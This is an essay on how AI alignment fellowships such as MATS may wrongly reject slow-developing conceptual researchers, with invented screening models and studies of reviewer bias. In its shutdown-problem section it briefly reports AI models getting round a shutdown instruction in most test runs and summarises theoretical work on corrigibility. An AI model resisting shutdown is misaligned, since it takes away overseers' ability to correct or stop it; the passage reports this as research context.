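# False negatives in screening for slow-developing conceptual alignment talent

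## What is a false negative in choosing conceptual alignment researchers?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, even as the systems grow more capable. Many newcomers enter the field by applying to programs in which a small share of applicants spend about three months on a research project under a mentor. A false negative, or miss, is someone the selection process turns away who would have become a good researcher with support.

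False negatives are most worrying in conceptual alignment research. This field studies what the alignment problem is and how people could solve it, mainly through argument, definition and mathematics rather than experiment. Some people may need many months or years with the subject before their ability becomes visible. If so, a three-month trial is too short to distinguish them from people who will never do the work well. Programs seldom follow the people they turn away, so direct measurements of false negatives are scarce. Much of the case for worrying about them therefore rests on what conceptual work is like and how programs choose people for it.

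### Conceptual work and why it is hard to judge

A system that is switched off can no longer reach its goal, so a capable system with almost any goal may have a reason to resist being switched off. The shutdown problem is how to build one that does not. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked for an agent that tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, repairs its safety measures when they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Elliott Thornley's narrower 2024 version asks that the agent shut down when someone presses a button, try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down and drops the rule against causing shutdown, since an agent about to do great harm perhaps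 ought to encourage people to stop it. For arguments about existential risk, it also limits the requirement to cases where the agent's actions would lead to human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Writing these definitions took no experiments, and choosing between them is a large part of the research. The next step is to prove theorems. Thornley uses six assumptions about an agent's preferences and choices to prove that an agent will reliably act to keep the button unpressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result, that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all of the 2015 criteria (five, in that paper's count) across a broad class of decision problems. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, but it is debatable whether the assumptions describe any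 system that people will build. Thorstad argues that results of this kind need substantial further assumptions before they show that a catastrophic system would be hard to switch off.

Experiments have not settled it either. Thorstad reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that the next step would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in three leading models. Thorstad objects to reading much into the first result because the task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe. Researchers still dispute how to state the problem eleven years after Soares and colleagues posed it.

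In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines conceptual research as research that others have to judge by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or formal check is available when they need a verdict. This is a little narrower than the definition above, since it leaves out mathematics that a proof can settle. It also leaves out Einstein's relativity, which is conceptually deep but made predictions that physicists could test. Carlsmith adds that some alignment ideas, such as early arguments about deceptive systems, became testable later as AI systems improved. Later tests help the field, but they come too late for a mentor who has to judge the person behind the idea in week ten.

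*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on what counts as success in a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. In a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, reasonable experts may disagree, and on some fuzzy tasks people make systematic errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, wrongly believed that an aether carried light, until repeated testing corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no safe version of this process, because the decisive test of a mistaken safety judgement could be the release of a dangerous system. They are writing about research done by AI agents, but research done by people is also hard to judge. If experienced researchers cannot quickly tell a good idea from a bad one, they will have trouble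 judging from newcomers' ideas which newcomers are promising.

Publications are less help in screening conceptual alignment researchers than they would be in other fields. Adam Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, observed that machine-learning conferences almost never published conceptual work, so most of the field's gains in peer review and prestige went to experimental work. That was five years ago, but where it still holds, conceptual newcomers lack the credential that reviewers find easiest to assess.

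### How newcomers get in

The usual path starts with an application to a short program, which is a mentored research fellowship of roughly two to four months. Some participants then receive an extension, which is further months of support, and after that they look for a job at a research organisation or a grant to work independently. At each stage somebody decides who continues. Any such decision is a screen, whether it is made by an application reviewer or by a mentor at the end of a program.

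For example, MATS, a large alignment fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, screens applicants in stages. They first fill out a form, which MATS expects to take one to two hours, on which they choose among seven broad tracks, including one called Theory. Those who advance apply to particular streams, each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda, and may have to complete interviews, work tests or writing samples. The program's length varies by cohort. MATS's *Program Overview* gave ten weeks for early 2025, and MATS advertised twelve for summer 2026. The current cohort runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, according to the *Autumn 2026* page, and the *Frequently asked questions* list twelve for the next one, which starts in January 2027.

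Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, besides messages and weekly meetings with a research manager. That comes to at least ten to twelve hours with the mentor over the program, though two or three hours a week is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group that hosts a stream. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at the end. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to extend for six to twelve months. MATS says it accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension.

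### Counting misses

The counts in this table are invented. A program has 1,000 applicants and 50 places.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would become good conceptual researchers if supported | 20 | 80 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Would not | 30 (false positives) | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of candidates who would succeed if the program supported them all, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The selection ratio is the share the program accepts, here 5%. A false positive is someone who passes the screen but does not become a good conceptual researcher, and here there are 30.

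This screen does much better than chance. Picking 50 candidates at random would find about five good researchers, and the screen finds 20. But it misses 80 of the 100 good researchers in the pool, even though more than nine in ten of its rejections are correct. It also gets 890 of its 1,000 decisions right, but rejecting everyone would have gotten 900 right, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when good candidates are rare.

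Only 30 of the 80 misses are mistakes, one for each place that went to a false positive. Even a perfect screen would miss the other 50, because there are 100 good candidates for 50 places. In general, when good candidates outnumber places, better judgement can't reduce the number of misses below the difference between the two. Better tests or longer trials can reduce the 30, but only more places, which usually means more mentors, can reduce the 50. People who complain about talented applicants being turned away often don't distinguish between the two kinds of miss, and a rejected applicant usually can't tell which kind they are, or whether they are a miss at all.

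Validity is the correlation between a screen's score and later performance, where 0 means the score carries no information and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Suppose the program gives a score of 3 to its top 25 applicants, 2 to the other 25 it accepts and 1 to everyone it rejects, and that 11 of the top 25 and 9 of the next 25 succeed. The correlation between score and success over all 1,000 applicants is then about 0.23.

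The program cannot calculate that figure, because it never learns what the 950 it rejected would have done. It can compare scores with results only among the 50 it accepted, where the correlation is about 0.08. The correlation is weaker in this group because everyone in it scored well, so their scores differ little, an effect called range restriction. A program that looked only at the 0.08 might conclude that its scores were nearly worthless, even though selecting by them had raised the share of future successes from 10% in the pool to 40% among its fellows.

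### Four ways to lose someone

The table covers one gate and the people who reached it. The field can lose a capable person in four ways:

- A program rejects the application.
- A program accepts the person, but no extension, job or grant follows.
- The person takes a rejection or a bad review as a verdict and quits, though other chances remain.
- The person never applies.

Programs have records of whom they rejected and who received an extension. They have almost no records of people who quit between attempts, and none of people who never applied. People decide whether to apply partly by guessing whether they would pass the screen, so a program's reputation for difficulty can deter people its reviewers would have liked, even though, strictly, no screen stopped them.

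The best-known account of discouragement is Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). Chan, then a researcher at ARC, had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from MATS (then called SERI MATS) and from REMIX, a program at the research group Redwood. Chan had met many more who were too scared to apply for any technical research position after one bad conversation with a senior researcher at a conference. In Chan's experience, others decide they are unfit and give up before anyone else has evaluated them.

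Chan thinks these people read too much into weak evidence. Reviewers often have only a short form and a CV, and even a work trial shows them only a few hours of work. Chan says reviewers in the first round of admissions to Berkeley's AI doctoral program are expected to spend around ten minutes on each application. Research taste, the sense of which questions are worth the effort, hardly shows at this stage, because almost everyone starts out with poorly thought-out ideas and improves with practice. Some rejections have nothing to do with the applicant's ability. Chan mentions shortages of places or money, and a very qualified candidate who was immediately rejected because of a clerical error and later hired by the same employer for the same job.

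In 2015 a workshop organiser judged that Chan's mathematics was probably too weak for AI safety, and Chan applied twice for internships at OpenAI without getting an interview. Beth Barnes, who contributed an appendix, never got an interview for an internship at a big technology company, and an AI lab declined to continue her fixed-term role. She also thinks she fell below the normal admission standard on the coding test for a machine-learning bootcamp. She attended anyway, and working alongside the other participants convinced her that she was not unusually slow. By the time of the post she was running ARC's evaluations project, which later became the independent organisation METR.

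These cases show that early evaluators in this field have been wrong about people who turned out well, but not how often. We know about Chan and Barnes because they persisted and succeeded, and nobody knows how many of those who gave up would have succeeded if they had persisted. Both are known largely for evaluations and other technical work, so neither is a clear example of a slow conceptual thinker. Chan says the post took about four hours to write and offers it as advice, warning that some readers need to hear the opposite.

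### Why misses are hard to see

When a program accepts the wrong person, it pays the stipend, a mentor gives up hours, and everybody can see when the project goes nowhere. When it rejects someone who would have done good work, which is a false negative, that work goes undone and no one at the program is in a position to notice. Success figures for participants do not help detect these mistakes. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but that figure covers only people it accepted.

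Following up rejected applicants would fill in part of that column, but the results would be hard to interpret. A miss is defined by what a person would have done with support, and rejection takes that support away. Someone without a mentor, an income or colleagues who know the subject may produce little and then leave for another career. Five years later, the program would find no papers by that person and might count the rejection as correct, even if it caused the failure. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants has the same problem, since only the accepted group received months of help.

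A false negative becomes visible only when the rejected person succeeds anyway. Such people tend to have had savings, unusual confidence or another way into the field, and the field mostly lost time by rejecting them. People without those advantages are more likely to leave, and outsiders can't tell which of them had the ability.

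## Why might a short program fail to recognise a good conceptual researcher?

There are two main explanations. A person may need more than three months to become good, or to produce anything that shows it, in which case more time would help. Or they may already think well, but in a way reviewers don't know and therefore mark down, which calls for different judges. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation on applicants to alignment programs, so the evidence comes from interviews, individual careers and other fields.

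### What experienced people told MATS

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people on behalf of MATS about the kinds of researcher AI safety needed. The interviewees were senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. Each interview was anonymous and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. The published account summarises the consensus and rarely includes how many people held a view, so readers usually can't tell majority views from minority ones.

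The account sorts people into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who learn from quick feedback. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but do the most good as managers and communicators. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Alex Turner, are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiment. Most can design and run experiments, but they choose them based on their own theoretical picture of the problem.

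According to yams and colleagues, Connectors often take a long time to produce useful work because they first have to absorb many different ways of thinking about the problem. Interviewees repeatedly said that reading and experiments don't fully develop the skill. Good Connectors also regularly argue with a network of people, the most useful of whom are short of time and often work in places that outsiders can't enter. A newcomer's pace therefore depends partly on access to these people, and someone who lives far from any alignment researcher might look slow for that reason alone.

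Conceptual work also offers fewer chances to find out that you are wrong. *MATS Models* (2022), John Wentworth's account of how he trained participants in that summer's MATS program, treats research as a search through an enormous space of theories, almost all of them useless. Experiments narrow the search quickly because they supply a lot of information. A person who works mainly by argument gets less of it, so an early mistake can last for months. yams and colleagues say that Connectors are more prone than Iterators to get stuck on an initial idea, and that many Connectors build models of the risk from advanced AI that no evidence can yet correct. Theorists can still get some evidence from everyday life. Wentworth has them ask what a theory would lead us to expect there and then check, but this skill takes practice.

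A new Iterator can join a team with a backlog of experiments and contribute while still learning, but a new Connector may spend the same months reading and arguing, with little to show for it. yams and colleagues conclude that judging Connectors heavily on short-term output does them a disservice, and that MATS should be more a residency for them than a bootcamp.

The same account explains why MATS would find that hard. The skills usually take years to develop and the research phase lasted ten weeks at the time, so MATS found it more reliable to choose applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". It also planned to weight its intake towards Iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. Under those policies, a reviewer may correctly judge that a slow developer isn't ready and turn them away because the program has no place for people who aren't.

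### Slow to develop or slow to notice

Interviewees thought Iterators were fairly easy to spot. If two researchers have spent equally long in academia and their papers are of the same quality, the one with more papers is probably the better Iterator. Connectors were "extremely difficult" to identify in advance, and their potential often became clear only once they were contributing to the field or talking regularly with others in it. A few interviewees thought a measure of general intelligence or a timed programming test would be enough, but most didn't. The most widely supported method was extended conversation with several experts, usually over several weeks.

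A ten-week program is long enough to recognise someone who is already capable, but it is less likely to provide several experts, since a fellow may get only ten or twelve hours with one mentor. The application stage provides neither the time nor the experts. If the interviewees are right, many already capable people are probably missed before the program starts, and more conversation at that point could prevent some of these misses. One interviewee proposed that MATS interview every applicant who passed an initial screen, arguing that this would be cheaper and more accurate than tests. Some mentors already interviewed over 10% of their applicants.

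A month of conversations with several experts would do less for someone who will be good in three years but isn't yet, because the experts could correctly find nothing remarkable. The interviews don't distinguish people whose ability develops late from people whose ability is present but hard to see, and both would look like a "long lead time" to a program.

A candidate's existing ability can stay hidden. Wentworth found theoretical skill the hardest to recognise, especially in people who explain themselves badly, which in his experience describes most aspiring theorists. Machine learning experience, by contrast, is visible on a CV, and good writers can submit samples of their work. Wentworth's remedy was to pair the theorist with a facilitator, who asks for concrete examples and repeats the idea back but never steers the conversation or adds ideas. He thinks vague intuitions are brittle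 and that a listener can easily replace one with something else by accident.

An admissions interviewer usually raises objections and watches how the candidate copes. A candidate with a good but half-formed idea could do badly in that kind of interview but well with an interviewer who draws the idea out. Wentworth was writing about training rather than admissions, and he was reporting one mentor's impressions from one summer. But a program could easily test this by giving the same candidates both kinds of interview.

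The 2024 interviews are expert opinion, and experts can describe only the Connectors whom somebody eventually recognised. The account does not mention anyone recording experts' judgements after several weeks of conversation and comparing them with what the candidates later achieved, so the preferred method may be the one in which experts feel most confident. The account also sets aside most purely theoretical work, for which it reports few jobs or grants, so it provides little evidence about researchers who never run an experiment.

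### What individual careers can and can't show

Publication dates give a rough idea of how long conceptual work takes. In October 2015 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues posted a paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In September 2016 he and four co-authors posted their theory of logical induction, a much more general answer to the same problem and one of the best-known results in mathematical alignment research. Vanessa Kosoy published an agenda for a mathematical theory of alignment in 2018. In 2020 she and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. The work took longer than these gaps of about one and two years, since both Garrabrant and Kosoy had been working on such questions before the earlier date.

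Alex Turner is closer to a counterexample. By his own account, he began studying for alignment research in 2018, as a graduate student. That September he posted attainable utility preservation, a proposal to limit an AI system's side effects by penalising changes in its ability to achieve other goals. It became part of his doctoral research. He posted the proposal only months after he began studying, but that is still longer than a ten-week program, and he already had a university place and training in computer science.

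So not all conceptual researchers need years, but three cases are too few to show what is typical, and these three were chosen because they succeeded. Others may have worked for just as long on similar questions and produced nothing. A program deciding whether to wait for someone needs to know how many such people there are for each one who succeeds, as Garrabrant did. A publication date also marks the end of a piece of work. Colleagues may have noticed the author's promise long before then, in which case a good screen could have detected it too.

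According to yams and colleagues, abilities tend to converge with experience, and Iterators with enough experience often fit roles designed for Connectors. Some future conceptual researchers may therefore get in as experimenters. A screen that favours experimental skill would miss fewer of them than it seems to, although it would still miss those without that skill.

### Are early stars and late stars the same people?

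Other fields have far more data on slow starters. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults who had reached the top international level in science, music, sport or chess. They asked whether outstanding young performers and outstanding adults were largely the same people.

The best data come from sport, where researchers have followed young athletes forwards and traced adult athletes backwards. Most athletes who competed internationally as juniors, usually in their teens, didn't reach that level as seniors (82%), and most senior internationals hadn't competed internationally as juniors (72%). If there are 100 junior internationals, 18 of them become senior internationals and make up 28% of a senior group of about 64. The two groups together contain about 146 people,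 and only 18 of them, or 12%, belong to both. (The review gives 13%, presumably from unrounded figures.) This is what Güllich and colleagues mean when they say that nearly 90% of early and later stars are different people.

They found much the same in chess, where they compared the world's top ten players under 14 with the later adult top ten, and among British students, where they compared top school leavers with later graduates of elite universities. Their most extreme figure is that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings were 99% different people. This figure deserves less attention because groups making up 1% and 5% of a population can overlap by at most a fifth on this measure, even if everyone in the smaller group is also in the larger one.

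Early performance is still a good guide. Athletes who reached international junior championships had about 49 times the odds of reaching senior ones that other athletes had. To see how both findings can hold, imagine 100,000 young athletes, of whom 1,000 compete internationally as juniors. At the rates above, 180 of the 1,000 will become senior internationals, as will about 460 of the other 99,000. A selector who backs only the 1,000 chooses well, since their chance is 18% and the others' is about 0.5%, but still misses 72% of the future senior internationals because the selected group is so small.

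Güllich and colleagues also make the bolder claim that, among the very best adults, those with the highest peak performance tended to perform worse early on. They report that 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had lower citation rankings early in the period studied than 1,595 nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than players ranked fourth to tenth, but ratings 62 points lower at age 14. The chess comparison is between groups of 15 and nine players. If the pattern were real and general, a program choosing between two excellent applicants might do better to take the one who had progressed more slowly.

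Several critics think the pattern is an artefact of studying only elites. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, and that looking only at elite performers reverses the correlation. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* criticises research on expertise more broadly, on the grounds that elite samples are selected for the success researchers want to explain.

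An invented example shows how the reversal works. In a group of 100 people, 20 are strong both early and as adults, 20 only early, 20 only as adults, and 40 never. Early strength is a good sign in this group, because 20 of the 40 early achievers become strong adults (50%), against 20 of the 60 others (33%). If people strong at either stage count as elite, 60 qualify. Among those 60, half of the early achievers are strong adults, compared with all 20 of the weak starters, because weak starters qualify only if they become strong later. Studying only the elite therefore makes early strength look like a bad sign.

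Güllich and colleagues anticipated two statistical objections, range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones), and replied that neither explains a negative link between early and adult performance. This reply doesn't address the kind of selection Nivard describes, which can produce a negative link, though it doesn't necessarily explain every comparison. Selection on adult performance alone would normally weaken a positive link without reversing it. A reversal becomes likely when early achievement also helps people enter the dataset, as it plausibly does for Nobel nominees, whose early papers can help get them nominated.

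The claim that slow starters go further is therefore doubtful. The objection doesn't affect the simpler finding that most adult stars weren't early stars, because that finding doesn't depend on comparing elites with one another. It is still weak evidence about alignment, because the review mostly compares childhood or the teens with adulthood, whereas most applicants to alignment programs are adults, many with degrees. Sport and chess also give young people constant, objective feedback, which conceptual research does not. The arithmetic about small selected groups does apply to alignment, and would even if conceptual researchers developed no more slowly than anyone else.

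### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

The second explanation concerns how reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas. The review found that Nobel laureates had more experience of other disciplines and occupations than scientists who had won only national awards. This compares elites with each other, so it has the weakness Nivard describes. But people who come to alignment from elsewhere bring ideas that alignment reviewers haven't met, and researchers have studied how reviewers in medicine and the natural sciences treat such ideas.

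For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at an American medical school for new research ideas on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers to judge the 150 proposals, which averaged about six pages. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which gave 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or what other evaluators thought of it.

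A librarian labelled each proposal with the standard keywords used to index medical papers. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked the proposals for novelty by the share of their keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. This measure detects unusual combinations of topics and methods, but it would miss a new argument about a familiar topic, which is a common form of novelty in conceptual work.

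With topic, length, the author's publication record and other features held constant, the most novel proposal would score an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, a big gap on a ten-point scale. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

This estimate is less certain than it looks because the experimenters could assign evaluators at random but not novelty, so novel proposals may have differed from the rest in other ways. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments reveal a penalty that other differences had hidden, and they report that adding more controls generally made the estimate more negative. However, they had the necessary background information only for authors at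 the host university, so the 689 scores in this analysis come from at most 72 proposals, which is few for so many adjustments. The result is best read as evidence that reviewers may undervalue very novel work compared with similar but less novel work, not that novel proposals did much worse overall.

Another result from the same experiment is better supported because it uses the random assignment. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of roughly one point between the closest and the most distant. The researchers think this is because experts see more of a proposal's faults. They found no sign that experts close to the subject were especially hard on novel proposals. If a program's mentors read applications in their own area, this result suggests that streams with specialist readers might score applicants more harshly than streams with generalists.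 Comparing raw scores between the two could then lead the program to reject good people because of who read their applications.

The evidence on who wins prestigious fellowships is observational and covers more applicants. In *What Matters in Funding*, Ayoubi, Barbosu and colleagues analysed 2,494 applications made between 2015 and 2019 for the Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for early-career professors in the United States and Canada. About 16% of the applications succeeded. They used software to compare each research plan with the abstracts of the applicant's earlier papers and with articles in *Nature* and *Science*. They called a plan coherent if it closely resembled at least one of the applicant's papers, and aligned if it closely resembled at least one recent article in those journals.

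About 18% of aligned applications won, compared with about 13% of the rest. After adjusting for publications, citations, university, age and other characteristics, Ayoubi and colleagues estimated that alignment raised the chance of winning by 7.8 percentage points. This advantage fell by about 0.4 points for each year since the matching article appeared. After the same adjustments, coherence with past work had no clear effect across the full sample.

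Coherence and alignment both helped in the life sciences and chemistry. In physics, the working paper found an effect of coherence alone, while the abstract of the published version, *Research Direction and Science Evaluation* (2025), emphasises that publications and citations outweighed the direction of an applicant's research. The physics result evidently depends on the analysis or on how one describes it.

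These figures show that plans resembling recent prominent work did better, but they can't show that the committees were wrong to prefer them. *Nature* and *Science* try to publish on important subjects, so a plan that resembles their articles may deserve to win, as Ayoubi and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also left out mathematics, computer science and economics, which are among the fields closest to conceptual alignment research, because their databases covered publications in those fields poorly. Every applicant was already a professor, and the average applicant had nearly 28 publications. A newcomer to alignment may have none, which would leave reviewers with little to judge except the idea.

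Alignment funders may also prefer familiar work. The funders in the 2024 interviews said they would rather see proposals in a few established directions than in many speculative new ones.

### When marking down the unfamiliar is sound

A reviewer could reply that most unfamiliar ideas are bad. When yams and colleagues asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of such people don't have very good ones. Boudreau and colleagues also concede that very novel proposals might be worse on average. If so, a reviewer who marks them down may be using good information about how such ideas usually turn out.

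In an invented example, a program has 50 places and 1,000 applicants. Eight hundred applicants think in familiar ways, and 90 of them would become good researchers. The other 200 think in unfamiliar ways, and ten of them would become good researchers. Reviewers judge both groups equally well, and in each group they are impressed by half of the good applicants and a tenth of the rest. They are therefore impressed by 116 familiar applicants, of whom 45 (39%) are good, and 24 unfamiliar ones, of whom five (21%) are good. A program that wants as many good researchers as possible should give all 50 places to impressive familiar applicants, and can expect about 19 good researchers. Reserving ten of those places for impressive unfamiliar applicants would gain about two good researchers and lose about four.

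The reviewers in this example have no prejudice, but the program still misses every good unfamiliar thinker in the pool. So the complaint that alignment programs overlook unusual people can be true even if their reviewers do their job well. Anyone who thinks the field needs those people in particular still has reason to worry, even though the policy is sound.

Two things could overturn the reviewers' case. First, the reserved places would be justified if a good unfamiliar researcher were worth more than about twice as much as a good familiar one. This could be true, since yams and colleagues say that experienced Connectors can change the direction of the whole field, but Connectors aren't necessarily unfamiliar, and nobody has measured the difference in value. Second, reviewers may be less perceptive about unfamiliar work, so they miss more of the good and discount the rest too steeply. Boudreau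 and colleagues favour this explanation of their results. They think experts misread very new ideas by forcing them into old frameworks. If so, averaging more reviewers' scores won't help, because the reviewers will tend to make the same mistake.

A medical funder could in principle find out which explanation is right by funding some low-scoring novel projects and seeing what they achieve. This is harder in alignment, because so much of its conceptual work gets no such test. In the comments on the forum post *how do we know that good research is good*, one reader suggested that people can also judge research by arguing about the reasons for thinking it will help. The reply was that agreement among researchers already consists of such argument, and that this is crucially different from directly observing that the research was useful. If agreement among established researchers is the only available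 standard, their shared mistakes about unfamiliar work will affect both their decision to reject a newcomer's approach and any later judgement of whether that decision was right.

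## How many capable people does an early, noisy screen miss?

Nobody can directly count the capable people an alignment program misses, but a small model shows how many to expect from a screen of a given accuracy. It also shows which remedies would help, and whom. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real program.

### A model with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places. Each has a score from the screen and an eventual ability, meaning how good a conceptual researcher they would become with support. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are measured in standard deviations, which describe how far people typically fall from the average. The 50 people with the highest ability count as capable, and the program accepts the 50 with the highest scores. The top 5% of a normal distribution starts 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so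 that is the cutoff for both ability and score.

The validity, r, sets how closely scores follow ability:

score = r × ability + √(1 − r²) × luck

Luck is everything that affects the score but is unrelated to eventual ability, such as a hurried reviewer or a question that happened to suit the applicant. It also follows a normal distribution. The square root keeps the spread of scores the same for any value of r.

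At r = 0.5, the score is half the person's ability plus 0.866 times their luck. Someone who is only just capable, with an ability of 1.645, has an expected score of 0.82 and needs another 0.82 from luck to pass. That requires luck at least 0.95 standard deviations above average, which 17% of people have. Someone with an ability of 3 has an expected score of 1.5 and a 43% chance of passing. The average chance for capable applicants is about 24%, so the screen finds about 12 of the 50 and misses 38. It would find about 7 at r = 0.3 and 20 at r = 0.7. Choosing at random would find two or three.

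Published tables give the same answers. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) lists the share of an employer's hires who would be satisfactory for many combinations of base rate, selection ratio and validity. When the base rate and selection ratio are both 5%, that share is 14% at r = 0.3, 24% at r = 0.5 and 39% at r = 0.7. The share of capable applicants whom the screen finds is the same here, because there are as many places as capable people. Waller calls this second share sensitivity in *TaylorRussell*, a software version of the tables.

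Taylor and Russell, who worked at the manufacturer Western Electric, wanted to show that employers were too pessimistic about tests. By the usual standard of the time, a test with a validity of 0.5 was only 13% as good as a perfect one. But an employer using such a test here would raise the share of good hires from 5% to 24%. The employer could be pleased with that gain even though the test still misses 38 of the 50 capable applicants.

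The earlier example, in which a screen with 50 places found 20 of 100 capable applicants, also corresponds to a validity of about r = 0.5 in this model. The correlation given there was lower, at 0.23, because it compared three bands of scores with a yes-or-no outcome, which discards most of the differences between people.

### Few wrong rejections, many misses

The 38 misses are only 4% of the 950 rejections. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (2019) calls this share the false omission rate and treats reducing it and reducing the number of false negatives as separate goals.

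*Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) estimates something close to this rate for a large conference that rejected some papers after a first phase of reviewing. The organisers had sent 231 papers to the second phase regardless of their scores, because reviews were missing or the reviewers had little confidence, and eventually accepted 16 of them. From the later reviews of these papers, the organisers estimated that 2.9% of first-phase rejections might have been accepted after a full review, and concluded that there were very few false negatives. But 2.9% of 950 rejections would be about 28 people, more than half of the capable applicants in the model. The estimate also counts a rejection as a mistake only if the paper would later have been accepted, so it misses good papers that every reviewer would have disliked.

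The model so far has 50 places for 50 capable people, so every miss is a screening error. With only 30 places, even a perfect screen would miss 20. At r = 0.5, the screen finds about 8 capable people and misses about 42, so about 22 of the misses are screening errors.

### Adding slow development

An applicant whose eventual ability is two standard deviations above average is among the top 23 or so of the 1,000. At r = 0.5, their expected score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so they need another 0.645 from luck to pass. Luck has a standard deviation of 0.866, so they need to be 0.645 / 0.866 = 0.745 standard deviations luckier than average. About 23% of people are that lucky, so the applicant has about a 23% chance of passing.

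Suppose this person develops slowly, which lowers their score by one standard deviation when they apply. Their expected score is then 0, the same as an average applicant's. To pass, they need to gain 1.645 from luck alone, which is 1.645 / 0.866 = 1.90 standard deviations of luck. The chance of that is about 3%. If slow development lowers their score by only half a standard deviation, the chance of passing is about 9%.

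Very able people are more likely to pass than those who are only just capable, so these figures average over everyone above the bar. If ten capable applicants in each round developed one standard deviation more slowly than usual, the program would accept about one of them every three rounds. It would accept two or three per round from ten equally able applicants who developed at the usual pace.

These figures depend on slow developers being too few to affect r. If they are common, slow development is one of the reasons r is as low as 0.5, and the 38 misses already include them, so adding a separate number of slow developers to the total would count them twice. Either way, the size of the penalty is a guess, because no program appears to have measured how far behind its slow but eventually capable applicants are when they apply.

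### Three remedies compared

A program could use a better test, offer more places or look at people again some months later. The table starts from r = 0.5 and 50 places. Its last two columns are for the applicant with an ability of 2, one assuming the usual pace of development and the other assuming slow development that lowers the early score by one standard deviation.

| | Capable people found, of 50 | Chance of passing at the usual pace | Chance of passing if slow |
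|---|---|---|---|
| One look, 50 places | 12 | 23% | 3% |
| Better test (r = 0.7), 50 places | 20 | 37% | 4% |
| One look, 100 places | 19 | 37% | 7% |
| Average of two independent looks, 50 places | 17 | 31% | 2% if still behind, 10% if caught up |

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 finds about as many capable people as doubling the number of places, and doing both would find 29. But with 100 places and r = 0.5, about 81 of the people accepted would not become good researchers, compared with 38 with 50 places, and each of them would use a mentor's time.

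The better test barely helps the slow developer. Even at r = 0.9, the slow developer's chance is only about 3%, compared with 64% for the applicant who develops at the usual pace. A better test measures current ability more accurately, and the slow developer is not currently in the top 5%. A longer coding test or more careful marking could therefore halve a program's misses with almost no benefit to its slow developers. Extra places help them more by lowering the cutoff, but still leave them with a chance of only 7%.

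A test that detects how quickly someone is improving might do better for slow developers, since it would reduce the penalty itself. We can't tell from the model whether such a test exists.

### When a second look helps

Two looks are better than one because good luck on one occasion tends not to recur on the other. If luck on the two occasions is independent, averaging the two scores raises r from 0.5 to about 0.63, and the screen finds 17 capable people instead of 12. If the luck has a correlation of 0.5, r rises only to about 0.55 and the screen finds 14. If the second look repeats all the errors of the first, the ranking stays the same and the screen still finds 12.

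Robson (1964), in *Note on Repeated Selection in the Normal Case*, studied the mathematics of repeated selection for plant breeders, who may screen the same population year after year. Robson assumed that errors were independent from one cycle to the next. This is plausible for plants, since the weather changes each season, but less so for an applicant who sends the same essay to a reviewer with the same opinions about which ideas are promising. Someone who explains themselves badly will probably do so both times. If the second look comes too soon, a slow developer's slowness also lowers both scores, which is why averaging two early scores gives them an even lower chance of passing than a single score.

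If the program waits long enough for the person to catch up and averages the two scores, their chance rises to 10%. Using only the later score would raise it to 23%, the same as for anyone else of that ability. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but it also lowers the person's result because the first score was taken before they caught up.

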